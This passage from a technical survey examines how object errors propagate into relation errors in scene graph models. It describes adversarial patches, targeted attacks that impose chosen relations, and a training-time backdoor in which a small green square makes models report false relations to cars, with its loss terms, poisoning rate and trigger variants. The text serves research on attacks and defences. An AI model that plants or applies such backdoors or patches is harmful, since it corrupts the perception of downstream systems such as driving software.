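The model can also output a false relation for a pair of objects that has no true one. In its detection setting, Neural Motifs takes up to 64 candidate boxes per image, which makes up to 4,032 directed pairs. The researchers found that poor candidates swamped the model, so they made it assign "no relation" to every pair whose boxes do not overlap. Under this rule, an attacker who wanted to create many false edges with an invented object would probably need to give it a large box that overlaps many others.

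### Labels, boxes and shared image features

An error can affect a predicted relation through the object's label, its bounding box, or image features that the detector shares with the predicate classifier. A perturbation that flips the label often affects the other two as well.

The box determines which part of the image the classifier uses. Neural Motifs takes features from the region around both boxes and adds a small map that shows where each box lies. If a perturbation shifts the cup's box, both the features and the map change, which may change a relation such as "in front of". If the cup's box no longer overlaps the person's, the overlap rule removes the edge, even though the label is still "cup". Even on clean images, a perfect classifier that followed this rule would find only 91% of the annotated relations.

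PredCls gives the model the correct labels and boxes, so a perturbation can cause a false relation only through the image features. Isolating the effect of a wrong label would require a clean image and correct boxes, with one label replaced by hand.

Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, came close to this experiment by holding the labels fixed and removing the object features. They draw the predicate as the joint effect of the object features, the object classes and the surrounding image region. Their method first predicts the predicate normally. It then predicts it again with the object features replaced by an average or by zeros, while the labels and the region stay as they were. The final score is the difference:

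y† = y(x, z) − y(x̄, z)

Let x be the real object features, x̄ their replacement and z the labels. In the simplest version of the model, the score is a sum of one term for each of the three inputs. The label term is the same in the predictions made with x and x̄, so subtracting one from the other cancels it, whether the label is right or wrong. This should remove most of the label's direct influence on the predicate. The object features may still contain traces of the label, because some of the networks that compute them take provisional labels as input.

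Tang and colleagues designed the subtraction for skewed training data, in which "on" is far more common than "standing on". It would not correct a wrong object label, and a model that ignored labels would also lose the prior that rules out nonsense such as an apple parked on a table.

The relation stage can also introduce errors into the labels. *REACT++* (2026) points out that many two-stage models predict the object labels a second time while they predict relations. On the still images of PSG, detection accuracy was lower after this stage than before it, by 1 point of mean average precision for Neural Motifs with Tang and colleagues' subtraction and by almost 13 points for GPS-Net. In such models, the graph could contain a phone even if the detector labeled the cup correctly.

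### Wrong labels in 3D scans

Some of the most direct evidence comes from 3D scans of rooms. Heo and colleagues gave three models the outline of each object, so the models did not have to locate anything. The models got the predicate wrong 8% of the time when both object labels were right, 12 to 13% when one was wrong, and 18 to 20% when both were wrong.

The paper describes these as shares of all predicate errors, but they add up to only about 40%. They make more sense as error rates within each group. On that reading, one wrong label raised the risk of a wrong predicate by about half, and two wrong labels more than doubled it. Even with both labels wrong, about 80% of predicates were right, perhaps because many relations in these scans, such as "standing on", depend on the objects' positions. In an example from *SWORD* (2026), a model called SGFormer labeled a shelf as a fridge and then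 got the predicate wrong too, describing clothes as part of the fridge.

Object and relation errors may have a common cause, because an object that is half hidden or badly scanned is hard to label and its relations are hard to recognise. Heo and colleagues found that predicate errors rose with the model's uncertainty about the objects, even when both top labels were correct. Poor features could explain this without any wrong label. To show that wrong labels cause the relation errors, researchers need to change the objects and keep the edge predictor fixed.

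*RAG-3DSG* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds a 3D graph of a room from a sequence of colour and depth images, and describes objects and relations in words. A vision-language model often misdescribes partly hidden objects. For example, it can describe a table as a vase when a vase stands in front of the table. The system reconstructs each object in 3D, renders it from a clearer angle and compares the new description with the old ones. If the descriptions disagree, it describes the object again, with a reliably identified neighbour as context. A language model then infers the relations.

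The comparison used an earlier system, ConceptGraphs. Chang and colleagues first replaced only its objects, and then its method of predicting edges as well. The table gives recall for relations, in per cent:

| Dataset and measure | ConceptGraphs | New objects, old edge method | Full new system | Share of gain from new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneFun3D, R@5 | 80.2 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 65% |
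| SceneFun3D, R@10 | 95.0 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 21% |
| FunGraph3D, R@5 | 51.5 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 68% |
| FunGraph3D, R@10 | 84.6 | 89.4 | 91.4 | 71% |

In three of the four rows, better objects account for about two thirds of the gain. Chang and colleagues base their conclusion on the remaining row, where 95.6% looks close to 97.9%. But ConceptGraphs already scored 95.0% there, so the new objects added only 0.6 points of the 2.9-point gain. The other three rows support their argument much better. But the new objects may also differ in shape and position, so better names may not explain the whole effect.

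Recall leaves false edges uncounted, but a smaller test on eight indoor scenes did count them. Three human judges marked which objects and relations were valid:

| System | Valid objects | Valid relations |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs | 68% | 82% |
| ConceptGraphs with an added detector | 58% | 85% |
| RAG-3DSG | 82% | 91% |

The system with the most accurate objects also had the most accurate relations, but ConceptGraphs with an added detector had less accurate objects than plain ConceptGraphs and slightly more accurate relations. Object errors matter in these systems, but other factors also affect relation errors.

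### Changing how the relation classifier learns

In *A Reverse Causal Framework to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for the fault in training. They use "spurious correlation" to mean that one relation in an image influences the prediction of another. For example, if an image shows many people sitting on chairs, the model may predict "sitting on" for someone who is standing. The model can make this error even when all the object labels are right.

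In ordinary training, each batch consists of whole images, so a classifier sees many similar relations together. Sun and colleagues instead add relation features from other images to the batch. The classifier's losses on one batch determine how many examples of each predicate go into the next. This feedback from predictions to features is the "reverse" step in the paper's title. The method also favours varied object pairs for each predicate and limits the number of pairs without a relation.

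On Visual Genome's still images, this greatly increased the mean recall of Neural Motifs. The table gives mR@100 in per cent:

| Setting | Ordinary training | Reverse causal framework |
|---|---|---|
| PredCls | 16.8 | 41.4 |
| SGCls | 9.5 | 24.1 |
| SGDet | 8.5 | 19.9 |

However, the new framework does not change how the model works after training. The detector still supplies labels, boxes and features, and the classifier still turns them into predicates. The classifier became much better at choosing rare predicates, but the model lost about the same share of its mean recall when it had to identify the objects itself, which suggests that object errors were as harmful as before. The SGDet score was 51% of the PredCls score with ordinary training and 48% with the new framework. For SGCls, the proportion went from 57% to 58%.

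The varied object pairs may still weaken the label prior, because a classifier trained on "holding" with many kinds of object is less likely to link it to only a few. The scores in the table do not show whether this helps when a cup is mislabelled as a phone, because they come from unperturbed images and do not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

### Writing the graph in one pass

SceneGraphVLM, the model that writes the whole graph as text, has no separate detector or predicate classifier. Makarov and colleagues designed it as an alternative to systems with several stages, which, they argue, pass early errors on to later ones. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each piece of the correct text from the pieces before it, by minimising

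L = −Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, x)

where y_t is the next piece of text, y_<t is everything before it and x is the image with its instructions. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole graph. If the text lists the objects before the relations, the product splits into

P(G | I) = P(objects | I) · P(relations | objects, I)

This is the factorisation of Neural Motifs with boxes and labels merged into one factor. The model writes the boxes and labels first, then the relations. It also commits to labels, because once it has written "phone", the text it continues from no longer contains the 0.42 probability of a cup. It can still use the image and write "drinking from", but the design does not guarantee that it will.

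A model that predicted both labels and the predicate in parallel would not base the relation on a label it had already chosen. This would remove one source of error, but a perturbation could still alter all three predictions through shared image features. The model might also learn from training data to associate cups with drinking, even without an explicit table of biases.

Makarov and colleagues' results on video are consistent with object errors still causing relation errors. On PVSG, when the model used its own graph of the previous frame, 57.4% of its objects and 29.5% of its relations matched the annotation. A relation can match only if both of its objects do. If object errors were independent, both objects would match in about 33% of pairs (0.574 squared), only slightly above the 29.5%. This estimate is rough, since models may attach most relations to conspicuous objects that are easier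 to recognise, but it suggests that wrong objects could account for most of the unmatched relations.

The second stage of training discourages the model from predicting relations that involve doubtful objects. It uses reinforcement learning, scoring each graph the model generates. Part of the score is a penalty proportional to the square of the share of relations that match nothing in the annotation. If a graph has ten relations and four of them involve a mislabelled cup, the share is at least 0.4 and the squared term at least 0.16. Adding the penalties for unmatched objects and relations raised relation precision from 22.4% to 29.5%. Recall also rose slightly, from 19.2% to 20.2%, so the gain in precision did not come simply from leaving out correct relations.

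On Action Genome, SceneGraphVLM also produced fewer unmatched relations than OED, a one-stage video model that ranks many candidate triplets. Among the ten highest-ranked relations per frame, 38.7% of SceneGraphVLM's matched the annotation, compared with 26.7% of OED's. But OED found more of the annotated relations (33.5% against 27.8%). The models balance precision and recall differently, and these figures don't measure which would handle a flipped label better.

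In video, a wrong label can also carry over from one frame to the next when the model reads its own graph of the previous frame. Makarov and colleagues deliberately corrupted the earlier graphs during reinforcement learning to make the model less dependent on them. This stage raised the overall score on PVSG by about 19% when the model used its own previous graphs and by about 2% when it received correct ones. The gain was larger where errors could carry over, but the same stage also introduced new rewards and penalties, so the corrupted graphs may explain only part of the improvement.

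## Attacks that erase relations or impose chosen ones

An attacker who has all the weights of a scene graph model can target the relations it predicts as well as the objects. The attacker can try to erase relations, so that (person, holding, cup) drops out of the graph, or to impose chosen ones, so that (person, holding, knife) appears. Researchers have tried both attacks on trained models for still images.

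Erasing a relation is usually easier than imposing one. If a model ranks each triplet by the product of its three confidences, the attacker only has to lower one of them. In the earlier example of (person, holding, cup), lowering the cup's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the score from about 0.68 to 0.15. To impose a triplet, the attacker needs the model to have high confidence in all three chosen labels at once. If the attacker could impose any single label or predicate 80% of the time, and these successes were independent, a full triplet would appear in 51% of attempts and a graph with three objects and four relations in 21%. Real successes are not independent, because the label prior links them. Once the model labels an object in someone's hand as a knife, it may predict "holding" without further effort from the attacker.

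Erasing a true relation can also leave a false one in its place. If the classifier must choose one contact predicate for the person and the cup, lowering the score of "holding" far enough makes it choose the predicate with the next-highest score. In Action Genome, "not contacting" is one of the options, so the graph could contain (person, not contacting, cup) while the person is holding the cup.

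### A patch with two losses

In *Boosting Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Patches with Visual Relations*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced VRAP, a method for designing a patch that erases relations. They also wanted the patch to mislead models that caption images or answer questions about them, reasoning that all these tasks depend on how the objects in an image relate.

The patched image is

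x_adv = (1 − M) ∘ x + M ∘ δ

where x is the original image, δ is the patch, and M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. A scene graph model processes the patched image and returns class probabilities P_C for each object and predicate probabilities P_R for each ordered pair of objects. The attack then changes the patch to reduce two losses.

The object loss covers only the objects that the model still labels correctly, and adds up the highest class probability of each:

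L_d = Σ_i max P_C(x_adv | predicted label of i = true label of i)

Suppose the model correctly labels the person, the table and the cup, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. The loss is their sum, 2.35. If a new version of the patch lowers "cup" to 0.35 and raises "bottle", or any other wrong label, to 0.40, the model mislabels the cup. The cup then leaves the sum, and the loss falls to 1.75.

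The relation loss covers every ordered pair of objects, and adds up the probability of the likeliest predicate for each:

L_r = Σ_(i,j) max P_R(x_adv | i, j)

With three objects, the sum has six terms. A term is lowest when all predicates are equally likely, so with 50 predicates each would have a probability of 0.02. Reducing the loss therefore flattens the probabilities for every pair, whether or not the two objects have a true relation.

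The effect on the graph depends on whether the maximum includes the label "no relation", which Ma and colleagues do not specify. If it does not, the attack makes the real predicates less likely and "no relation" more likely, which erases edges. If it does, the attack also makes "no relation" less likely for the many unrelated pairs, and real predicates become more likely for them. The same loss could then erase true edges and add false ones.

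A drop in confidence may also have no effect on recall. If a patch halved the confidence of every relation, the ranking would stay the same, and so would R@K. But a system that keeps only relations above a fixed confidence could lose most of its graph.

The full attack minimises

L_d + λ L_r, with λ = 0.01

Ma and colleagues used a square patch of 80 by 80 pixels, which would cover about 1% of an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. They optimised one patch for all images, using at most two passes through 5,000 images from Visual Genome's validation set. They placed the patch at a random position and angle each time, so it had to work in any placement. An attacker can use such a patch without seeing the image in advance, but it is likely to do less damage than a patch computed for each image.

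The attacked model was Neural Motifs, in the version Tang and colleagues used for their work on biased training data. It probably ran without their subtraction method, since its mean recall on clean images was 15.8% in PredCls, close to the 16.8% that Sun and colleagues reported for ordinary training.

### Damage in the three test settings

For comparison, Ma and colleagues used Dispersion Reduction (DR), an earlier attack that reduces the variation among a network's internal image features. DR does not use object labels or relations. The table gives both attacks' results on Visual Genome, in per cent:

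| Setting | R@100, clean | R@100, DR | R@100, VRAP | mR@100, clean | mR@100, DR | mR@100, VRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredCls | 67.97 | 67.86 | 67.83 | 15.84 | 15.47 | 15.44 |
| SGCls | 40.05 | 37.83 | 37.35 | 8.50 | 7.97 | 7.85 |
| SGDet | 37.24 | 34.39 | 32.98 | 7.06 | 6.53 | 6.09 |

VRAP reduced R@100 by only 0.14 points (0.2% of the clean score) in PredCls, where the model receives the correct boxes and labels. The loss was 2.70 points (6.7%) when the model had to label the boxes itself, and 4.26 points (11.4%) when it also had to find them.

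Giving the model the correct objects, as PredCls does, removed nearly all of the drop in R@100. The perturbed pixels still reach the predicate classifier in PredCls, so R@100 should have fallen there too if the patch mainly disrupted predicates. This suggests that most of the missing triplets were lost because the model mislabelled or failed to find an object.

R@100 in PredCls may be a poor test of damage to the predicate classifier, because the image contributes little to the score. Zellers and colleagues' label lookup, which ignores the image, came within 3 points of the full model, so an attack that made the image useless might lower R@100 by no more than that. The image matters more for R@20, where the gap was 9 points. But VRAP reduced R@20 in PredCls by only 0.34 points, from 59.64 to 59.30, so the patch seems to have removed only a small part of what the image contributes.

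In PredCls, mean recall fell by 2.5% of its clean value, while ordinary recall fell by 0.2%. A likely reason is that, when the labels are correct, the model can still predict common predicates from the label prior but needs the image to recognise rarer ones. Mean recall fell much further in SGCls (7.6%) and SGDet (13.7%).

### Limits of the VRAP test

Ma and colleagues optimised this patch mainly against objects, using the SGCls model, where changing the labels lowers recall directly. In PredCls, the correct object labels replace the model's own, so the patch's changes to those labels have no effect. A patch optimised in PredCls against predicates alone might do far more damage there, so the test cannot establish that predicate classifiers are robust.

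The small weight on the relation loss adds to this problem. In an image with ten objects, the object loss can be at most 10. The relation loss has 90 terms and can be at most 90, but its weight of 0.01 reduces this to 0.9. These limits are only a rough guide to each loss's influence, because the optimisation depends on the gradients of the losses and not on their size. A direct comparison would need a patch optimised with the object loss alone. Ma and colleagues did not report one, so it is unclear whether the relation loss contributed anything.

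Ma and colleagues also did not report a control with a random or plain grey patch. Any patch hides what is beneath it, so even an unoptimised one may make a cup unrecognisable if it lands there. This could account for some of the 2.70 points lost in SGCls. If the DR and VRAP patches were the same size, they would hide about as much of the image, and the DR results would partly substitute for the missing control. VRAP's lead over DR in R@100 was 0.03 points in PredCls, 0.48 in SGCls and 1.41 in SGDet. The paper gave no margins of error, and a difference of 0.03 points could easily be chance.

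VRAP's clearest advantage was in SGDet with the 20 highest-ranked relations. DR lowered R@20 from 25.40 to 23.75, and VRAP lowered it to 21.96, about twice the drop. The patch was not optimised on the SGDet model, so poor transfer between models probably does not fully explain its small effect in PredCls. SGDet includes the detector's box errors as well as its label errors, which is another reason to think that the patch affected relations through errors in detecting objects.

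Recall also doesn't count any false relations the patch may have added, so VRAP's published scores don't show how many it caused. When the patch changes "cup" to "bottle", the model may replace (person, holding, cup) with (person, holding, bottle), but only the loss of the first relation affects recall. A test on data with negative labels, such as *Haystack* by Lorenz and colleagues, could count at least some of the added relations.

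The test also used digital patches on still images. On video, a patch in the scene would keep roughly the same position relative to the table while people and objects moved past it, so the model would recover some relations in some frames. Training the patch at random positions and angles might help it keep working, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

### Transfer to captions and answers

Ma and colleagues then pasted the patches onto the test images for OFA-Base, a model that writes captions and answers questions about images. They did not optimise the patches on OFA-Base, so this was a black-box attack on both a new model and a new task. The table gives four of the eight captioning measures, all of which compare the model's captions with human ones:

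| Image | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.60 | 31.33 | 146.49 | 25.48 |
| With DR patch | 40.22 | 30.45 | 138.16 | 24.30 |
| With VRAP patch | 39.94 | 30.27 | 138.62 | 24.20 |

Both patches made the captions worse, and DR, which makes no use of relations, did almost as much damage as VRAP. VRAP did more damage on seven of the eight measures, but by 0.36 points at most. On CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases, DR did more damage, by 0.46 points. SPICE is the most relevant measure here because it compares captions by their objects, attributes and relations, and VRAP led on it by only 0.10 points. Ma and colleagues describe VRAP's transfer as significantly stronger, but these figures hardly support that.

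The evidence is even weaker for question answering. Ma and colleagues list VQAv2, a large set of questions about images, among their evaluation data, but they report no accuracy on it. They show a few examples in which the patch changed an answer about a relation. These examples show that such errors can happen, but not how often they happen or whether a random patch would also cause them.

Ordinary disturbances can cause similar errors. *When Relations Break* (2026) tested several vision-language models on noisy and rotated images and found that their errors about relations were highly sensitive to both. Rotation is a debatable test because turning an image can change which object appears to be above another, though the paper argues that people mentally correct the orientation and infer the same relations. Noise does not raise this problem. A study of relation attacks on question answering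 should therefore include a random-noise control, as Nguyen and colleagues' survey did for detectors.

The captioning test also does not show whether a false scene graph causes false captions, because OFA-Base takes the patched image as input, not a scene graph. The patch probably disrupts image features that many vision models share. To test whether errors in the graph cause errors in a later task, researchers would need a captioning or question-answering system that uses the graph as input. They could then compare its outputs for the clean image's graph and the patched image's graph.

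### Driving the model towards a chosen graph

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Scene Graph Generation*, attempted the harder task of imposing relations. Their attacker chooses a target scene graph and perturbs the image to bring the model's output closer to it. They attacked five scene graph models in the SGCls and SGDet settings.

In general form, a targeted attack on a graph searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

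−Σ_i log P(o_i* | x + δ) − Σ_(i,j) log P(r_ij* | x + δ)

Here o_i* is the label the attacker wants for object i, and r_ij* is the predicate wanted for the pair i and j. A wanted label with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3.0 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. The attack can therefore lower the sum most by changing the parts of the graph that it has not yet imposed. In VRAP's object loss, by contrast, an object offers no further improvement once its label is wrong.

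A perturbation can only succeed if the model can output the target graph, and in SGCls the given boxes limit what it can output. Suppose an image has three boxes, for a person, a cup and a table, and the attacker takes the target graph from another image, in which a man in a hat rides a horse along a beach. That graph has four objects. The model cannot add a fourth box or move the other three, so no perturbation of the pixels can produce the whole target.

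Positions cause a similar problem. The horse in the target fills much of the picture, while the cup's box is small and close to the person's face. A match also requires the boxes to overlap, so a cup relabeled as a horse would not match the target's horse. The attack would score badly, and the model would look robust only because the attacker had set an impossible target.

Zhao and colleagues fix this mismatch with bounding box relabelling, which builds a reasonable target for the boxes the image actually has. In the kitchen example, the target could keep the three boxes and change only the cup's label to "knife", with "holding" as the relation between the person and the knife. The model could output this graph without moving any boxes.

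The predicate classifier in Neural Motifs receives the positions of the two boxes, so a target with the table above the person contradicts part of its input. A target that fits the boxes can still be hard to impose, because the label prior may make the classifier less likely to predict an unusual combination, such as a cup wearing a table. The attacker would then have to overcome this learned bias as well as the evidence in the image.

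*GLOW* (2024) describes an attack on object detectors that generates several plans, scores their consistency based on which objects commonly appear together and where they lie in a scene, and carries out the plan with the highest score. A plan to turn a small object near a hand into a knife would presumably score better than one to turn it into a horse. A similar check could help an attacker choose among target graphs, although *GLOW* does not cover relations.

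In SGDet, the model finds its own boxes, so the perturbation can move them, hide them or add new ones. This gives the attacker more freedom but creates another difficulty, because the model considers many more objects and pairs than the target contains. Neural Motifs, for example, can consider 4,032 ordered pairs. If the target has four relations and every pair counts equally, more than 99.9% of the relation terms in the loss concern pairs outside the target. Together, those terms could easily affect the gradient more than the four target relations do.

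Zhao and colleagues address this kind of interference with a two-step weighted attack, which excludes from the optimisation predicted objects and relation triplets that reduce the attack's performance. This should let the perturbation concentrate on the target, but it also gives the attack less control over the rest of the graph. A viewer might notice false relations elsewhere even when the chosen one appears as planned.

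### Measuring an imposed relation

Ordinary recall is even less suitable for imposed relations than for erased ones, because it can differ widely between attacks that produce the same false triplet. In the frame from the first section, three of the four annotated triplets involve the cup. Suppose an attacker wants to add (person, holding, knife). If the perturbation changes the cup's label to "knife", all three cup relations stop matching and R@20 falls to 25%. If it instead produces a false knife detection in another box and leaves the cup unchanged, R@20 can stay at 100%.

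Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, use a more suitable measure in their work on attacks during training. In simplified form, it replaces the annotated triplets with the set A of triplets that the attacker wants:

ASR@K = |A ∩ X_K| / |A|

X_K again stands for the K highest-ranked triplets. In the kitchen example, A contains only (person, holding, knife), so ASR@20 is 100% if that triplet reaches the top 20 and 0% otherwise. The measure counts only the relations on the attacker's list, so it would not include a false relation that the perturbation added by accident, such as (person, looking at, phone).

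The score also depends on K. A triplet at rank 90 counts as a success at K = 100, but a program that uses only the ten highest-ranked relations would never receive it. A useful report of a targeted attack would therefore give the imposed triplet's rank or confidence as well as the success rate.

### Later work on chosen relations

Few studies have followed, and Chang and colleagues describe research on the security of scene graph models as limited. A later paper, *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for Implicit Scene Interactions* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examines attackers with much less access to the model. In a "hard-label" attack, the attacker sees the model's final labels but no confidence scores. This makes it harder to find a change that works, because many small changes to the image leave the labels the same and give the attacker no sign of progress.

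Researchers have also begun to impose relations on models that answer questions about images without producing a graph. *GHOST* (2025) generates images that lead such models to report things that are not there. Most of its tests concern objects, but a small experiment included relations. The researchers chose images where the model answered "No" to a question such as whether someone was holding a knife, a clock was hanging on the wall or a boat was near the shore. They then optimised the embedding, the list of numbers used to generate the new image, until the first word of the model's answer changed to "Yes".

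The experiment comes close to imposing (person, holding, knife), since the attacker chooses the relation in advance. But *GHOST* generates a new image instead of changing the original's pixels within a fixed limit, so the new image may show what the question describes. If the boat has moved closer to the shore, "Yes" is the right answer. An object detector can help check whether an unwanted object has appeared, but the researchers did not use one here because these questions do not ask whether an object is present. They call the results preliminary. A stronger test would have people judge whether the relation is still absent from each generated image.

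## A backdoor that changes relations and leaves objects intact

The patch that Ma and colleagues designed did almost no damage when the model received the correct objects, but Chang and colleagues showed that a backdoor can corrupt relations without corrupting objects. They trained scene graph models that still recognise the objects in a picture but report false relations between them whenever a small patch appears in a corner. All the experiments used still images.

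Earlier backdoors in object detectors changed which objects were detected or how they were labeled. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, planted four kinds, whose triggers made the detector invent an object, hide one, relabel one nearby or relabel every object in the image. *ODPure* (2026) still describes detector backdoors as causing wrong, missing and invented objects. In a scene graph system, each of these errors would corrupt the graph's nodes and so lead to false or missing relations. *CIS-BA* (2025) reverses this, using the arrangement of objects in a scene as a trigger that makes the detector mislabel or miss objects.

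### The trigger and the poisoned images

In the attack by Chang and colleagues, the attacker trains a model and distributes it, for example as a file of weights that the developer of a driving system downloads. The attacker chooses one object class and one predicate, which are "car" and "in front of" in the main experiment. When the trigger is in the image, the model should change the predicate of every relation whose object is a car to "in front of", so (man, near, car) becomes (man, in front of, car). Relations whose subject is a car, such as (car, on, street), should stay the same, as should all labels and boxes.

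The trigger is a plain green square of 32 by 32 pixels near the bottom-left corner. The attacker does not know where the cars will be, so they cannot put the trigger on them. Having the trigger away from the cars makes the attack harder, because models predict a relation largely from the regions around its two objects. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which made a model label the pixels of cars as road, had better results with the trigger as close to the cars as possible.

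The poisoned data consisted of 530 images from Visual Genome, 0.7% of the training set, each with at least one relation to a car. Chang and colleagues added the green square to these images and changed the predicates of the car relations to "in front of". They left the object labels and boxes unchanged, then fine-tuned clean models with the poisoned images.

They also added two training losses. The first raises the score of "in front of" for the car pairs until it beats the strongest competing relations in the image. Without it, the model might output the false relation but rank it too low to enter the graph. The second loss makes the change depend on both the patch and the car. It penalises a high score for "in front of" when there is a car but no patch, or a patch but the object is not a car.

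### What to count besides recall

Suppose a photograph has three annotated relations: (man, near, car), (dog, behind, car) and (man, holding, bag). With the patch added, the backdoored model reports (man, in front of, car) instead of (man, near, car) and gets the other two right. Ordinary recall is 2/3, which again does not count the false relation.

Chang and colleagues therefore combine the attack success measure from the previous section with four others, each at a cutoff of K triplets:

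| Measure | Images | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Benign recall (BR) | clean | share of all annotated relations found, which is ordinary recall |
| Victim recall (VR) | clean | share of annotated relations to cars found |
| Triggered non-victim recall (TNR) | with patch | share of all other annotated relations found |
| Attack success (ASR) | with patch | share of car pairs for which "in front of" is among the top K |
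| False activation (FAR) | clean | the same share without the patch, for car pairs annotated with a different predicate |

In the photograph, attack success is 1/2, because one of the two car pairs received the attacker's predicate. TNR is 1/1. If the model reports neither false relation on the clean photograph, false activation is 0. The net success is

ΔASR@K = ASR@K − FAR@K

or 50 percentage points in this case. The subtraction matters because a model that always placed everything in front of cars would have an attack success of 100% without having learned anything about the trigger. Its false activation would also be 100%, and its net success would be 0.

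Victim recall is also useful because car relations are a small part of the data, so a model could miss all of them and still have nearly normal overall recall.

### Results on three models

Chang and colleagues attacked three models built on two designs, OvSGTR and Relationformer. OvSGTR takes both images and text as input, and they tested it in two settings. In the closed-set setting, it learned all 50 predicates during training. In the open-vocabulary setting, it learned 35 and had to recognise the other 15 by comparing image features with the predicates' names. Relationformer takes only images, and they tested it in the closed-set setting. All three models had to find and label the objects themselves (SGDet).

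The next table gives attack success and false activation at K = 100, in per cent, for three ways of training on the poisoned images:

| Training | OvSGTR, open vocabulary | OvSGTR, closed set | Relationformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images only | 0.4 and 0.4 | 12.1 and 12.1 | 21.4 and 21.2 |
| With the ranking loss | 53.6 and 14.5 | 21.2 and 20.8 | 29.7 and 29.5 |
| With both losses | 59.0 and 0.0 | 43.3 and 0.0 | 48.5 and 4.7 |
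| Net success with both losses | 59.0 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

Poisoned images alone did not produce a working backdoor. The two closed-set models learned to predict that things were in front of cars, but about equally often with and without the patch. The ranking loss strengthened this tendency, and only the second loss made it depend on the patch. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's training data, as in *BadDet*, may therefore fail with this attack, at least with so few images, because the version that worked requires control of the training itself.

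At K = 20, net success for the two OvSGTR settings was 27.1 and 18.3, less than half of their values at K = 100. It was still 41.2 for Relationformer, which ranked most of its false relations near the top.

The models lost little of their normal performance. This table compares each clean model with its backdoored version, again at K = 100:

| Recall, clean model → backdoored model | OvSGTR, open vocabulary | OvSGTR, closed set | Relationformer |
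|---|---|---|---|
| All relations, clean images (BR) | 19.1 → 18.8 | 39.4 → 37.1 | 29.0 → 27.9 |
| Relations to cars, clean images (VR) | 7.1 → 6.8 | 36.8 → 40.3 | 27.7 → 27.1 |
| Other relations, images with patch (TNR) | 19.4 → 17.8 | 39.1 → 36.0 | 29.0 → 27.7 |

A developer who downloaded the backdoored Relationformer and measured a recall of 27.9% would have little reason to suspect a backdoor. The false activation of 4.7% might be a better clue, since the clean model's was 0.7%, but only someone who checked cars and "in front of" would find it. False activation gives no such clue for the two OvSGTR models.

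The main results do not include a separate score for object detection on images with the patch, but the attack measure provides some evidence. A triplet counts only if both of its objects match the annotation, so each counted success is an imposed relation between two correctly detected objects. In the open-vocabulary setting, the model must have found both objects in at least 59% of the car pairs, although it ranked only about 7% of their true relations in the top 100 on clean images. TNR also depends on correct objects, and it fell only slightly, so widespread damage to labels or boxes is unlikely.

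The backdoor was less selective than intended in at least one example from the open-vocabulary model, where the patch also imposed "in front of" on a relation to a bus. None of the five measures counts such errors directly. They also exclude most car pairs, because those pairs have no annotated relation. The total number of false edges the patch adds to a graph is therefore unknown.

### "Lying on" a car

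"In front of" is a convenient predicate for the attacker because many things are in front of cars. An annotator who labeled a man standing by the bonnet as "near" the car did not rule out that he was also in front of it. Some of the relations counted as successful attacks may therefore be true.

Chang and colleagues repeated the attack with "lying on", a relation that rarely holds between a car and another object. Net success was 58.4 on the open-vocabulary OvSGTR and 46.9 on Relationformer, compared with 59.0 and 43.8 for "in front of". Clean recall was 17.9% and 29.1%, respectively. This test is stronger evidence for spurious relations than the "in front of" test because nearly all of the relations it imposes must be false. It also suggests that the attack does not depend on the label prior, since an attacker who controls the training can change what the model learns about cars.

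The trigger could also be varied. On the open-vocabulary OvSGTR, squares with sides of 16 and 64 pixels had the same net success as the original. Net success was 50.4 with a black square, 54.3 with a semi-transparent text watermark, and 54.8 with a patch in a randomly chosen corner. A watermark would be easy to keep in the same place in every frame of a video, but Chang and colleagues did not test this.

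### The global context route

The patch lies far from most of the cars, so the models need some way to carry information about it to the car's relations. Both designs have one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding Scene Graph Boundaries*, introduced OvSGTR, which represents the edge from object i to object j as

e_ij = f([v_i, v_j, r])

Here v_i and v_j describe the two objects, r describes the image as a whole, the square brackets join the three lists of numbers, and f is a small two-layer network. The model computes r with a learned query that collects information from the entire image, and uses the same r for every pair. The extended version of the model in *From Data to Modeling* (2025) keeps this global context route.

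*Relationformer* (Shit, Koner and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same formula with a three-layer network. They included r because relations depend on the rest of the scene, and this raised R@100 from 29.4% to 31.3%.

In an image with ten objects, r enters the predictions for all 90 ordered pairs. If one of the objects is a car, it is the object of the relation in nine of these pairs, and the attack should change only those nine. This is possible because f can learn to respond to a combination, such as a sign of the patch in r together with a car in v_j. If the model added separate scores for the two objects and the scene, a change in r would raise the score for "in front of" by the same amount for every pair.

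#### Replacing one vector

To test whether the backdoor uses this route, Chang and colleagues ran each backdoored model on the same image with and without the patch. They then repeated the run with the patch, replacing r with the r from the run without it but keeping the two object vectors from the image with the patch.

| Model and imposed predicate | Net success | Net success with clean r |
|---|---|---|
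| OvSGTR, open vocabulary, "in front of" | 59.0 | 0 |
| OvSGTR, closed set, "in front of" | 43.3 | 0 |
| Relationformer, "in front of" | 43.8 | 1.0 |
| OvSGTR, open vocabulary, "lying on" | 58.4 | 0 |
| Relationformer, "lying on" | 46.9 | 0.2 |

An intervention could also stop the attack by breaking the model, but recall on the other relations did not fall. In the "lying on" test, it rose on images with the patch from 16.6% to 18.4% for OvSGTR and from 28.1% to 28.7% for Relationformer.

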